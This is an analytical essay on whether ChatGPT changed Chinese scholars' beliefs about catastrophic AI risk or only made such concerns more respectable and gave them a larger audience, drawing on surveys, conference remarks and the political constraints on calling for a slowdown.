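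If experience of language models made people fear AI, those who knew the models best should have been the most afraid. In Zeng's survey, however, respondents from psychology, medicine and the humanities supported a pause more often than those in AI and computer science. Corvino and Li likewise found that Tsinghua students, who said they were more familiar with AI, were less likely than those at Peking University to expect it to surpass human intelligence. Neither survey supports the idea that using a chatbot alarms people. This evidence isn't decisive, because people who like AI choose to work on it, and a pause would interrupt their careers.

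### Believing it, saying it and being heard

ChatGPT could have transformed the Chinese debate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose one professor has thought since 2018 that superintelligence might end humanity, but publishes an article saying so only after ChatGPT, when his colleagues no longer laugh at the idea. A second has said the same thing at every conference since 2018, but a newspaper first reports it in 2023. A third starts to believe it only after ChatGPT. All three look like new converts from outside, but only the third has changed his mind.

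A new belief is the easiest change to detect because it conflicts with something the person said earlier. Few of the scholars with texts from both before and after ChatGPT show such a conflict. The clearest case is Zeng, who moved from recommending research to asking for a slowdown, but even he had always thought that superintelligence might be catastrophic.

There is better evidence that the subject became more respectable. Singer and colleagues write that the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit "legitimized" AI safety as a possible policy priority in China. On their account, this was due to international recognition, and only indirectly to ChatGPT. Yao may be an example. His earliest known text on the subject is the October 2023 paper with Hinton and Bengio, but according to Sheehan, he had been mentioning issues related to AI safety in talks since around 2020, and did so more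 often and more urgently from 2023. If the early talks were about loss of control, he was already concerned about it before ChatGPT and became more outspoken in 2023, but they could have been about something milder, such as unreliable software. In July 2024 he told the opening session of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in front of the Chinese AI industry, that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", which is much blunter than anything in the Ditchley statement.

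Concern about these risks had become respectable, but scholars still disagreed about them, even some who had earlier worried together. At that same conference, Gao Wen, who co-wrote the 2021 paper that called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion, described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen argued for urgently shifting research towards safety.

The larger audience is the change most clearly caused by ChatGPT. Millions of people were talking about it, which gave editors a reason to ask philosophers for articles and conference organisers a reason to schedule sessions on safety. Zhang Bo gave his warning in Wuzhen shortly before ChatGPT came out, and he would probably have had many more listeners six months later. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes comments by scientists like Zhang as among the most authoritative domestic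 views that Chinese laypeople with a moderate interest in AI will have come across.

Writing for an audience can also create beliefs. A specialist in Marxism whom a journal asks for three thousand words on ChatGPT has to decide, perhaps for the first time, what he thinks about machines that might replace people. He may have held no view until he began to write. Such invitations could account for a good part of the philosophical writing of 2023, so the articles alone can't show whether ChatGPT persuaded their authors or only prompted them to form a view.

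Many scholars kept raising the subject after attention moved on, which suggests they weren't only following a fashion. Zeng, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were still issuing warnings two or three years later, after DeepSeek had made the national mood optimistic. Money is also unlikely to have kept the wider field going. EconoTimes reports that Nick Corvino, who co-wrote the student survey, described independent safety researchers in China in October 2026 as having "basically no money". Famous professors, however, don't depend on that kind of funding.

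The political risk of speaking now depends on what a scholar recommends. In September 2026, after American AI executives renewed their calls to slow down, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to Lee. The warning that the Party journal *Qiushi* published two months later didn't call for a slowdown. A Chinese scientist therefore has official support for describing the danger, but has to contradict the foreign ministry to repeat Zeng's request to slow down, so anyone who repeats it is probably sincere.
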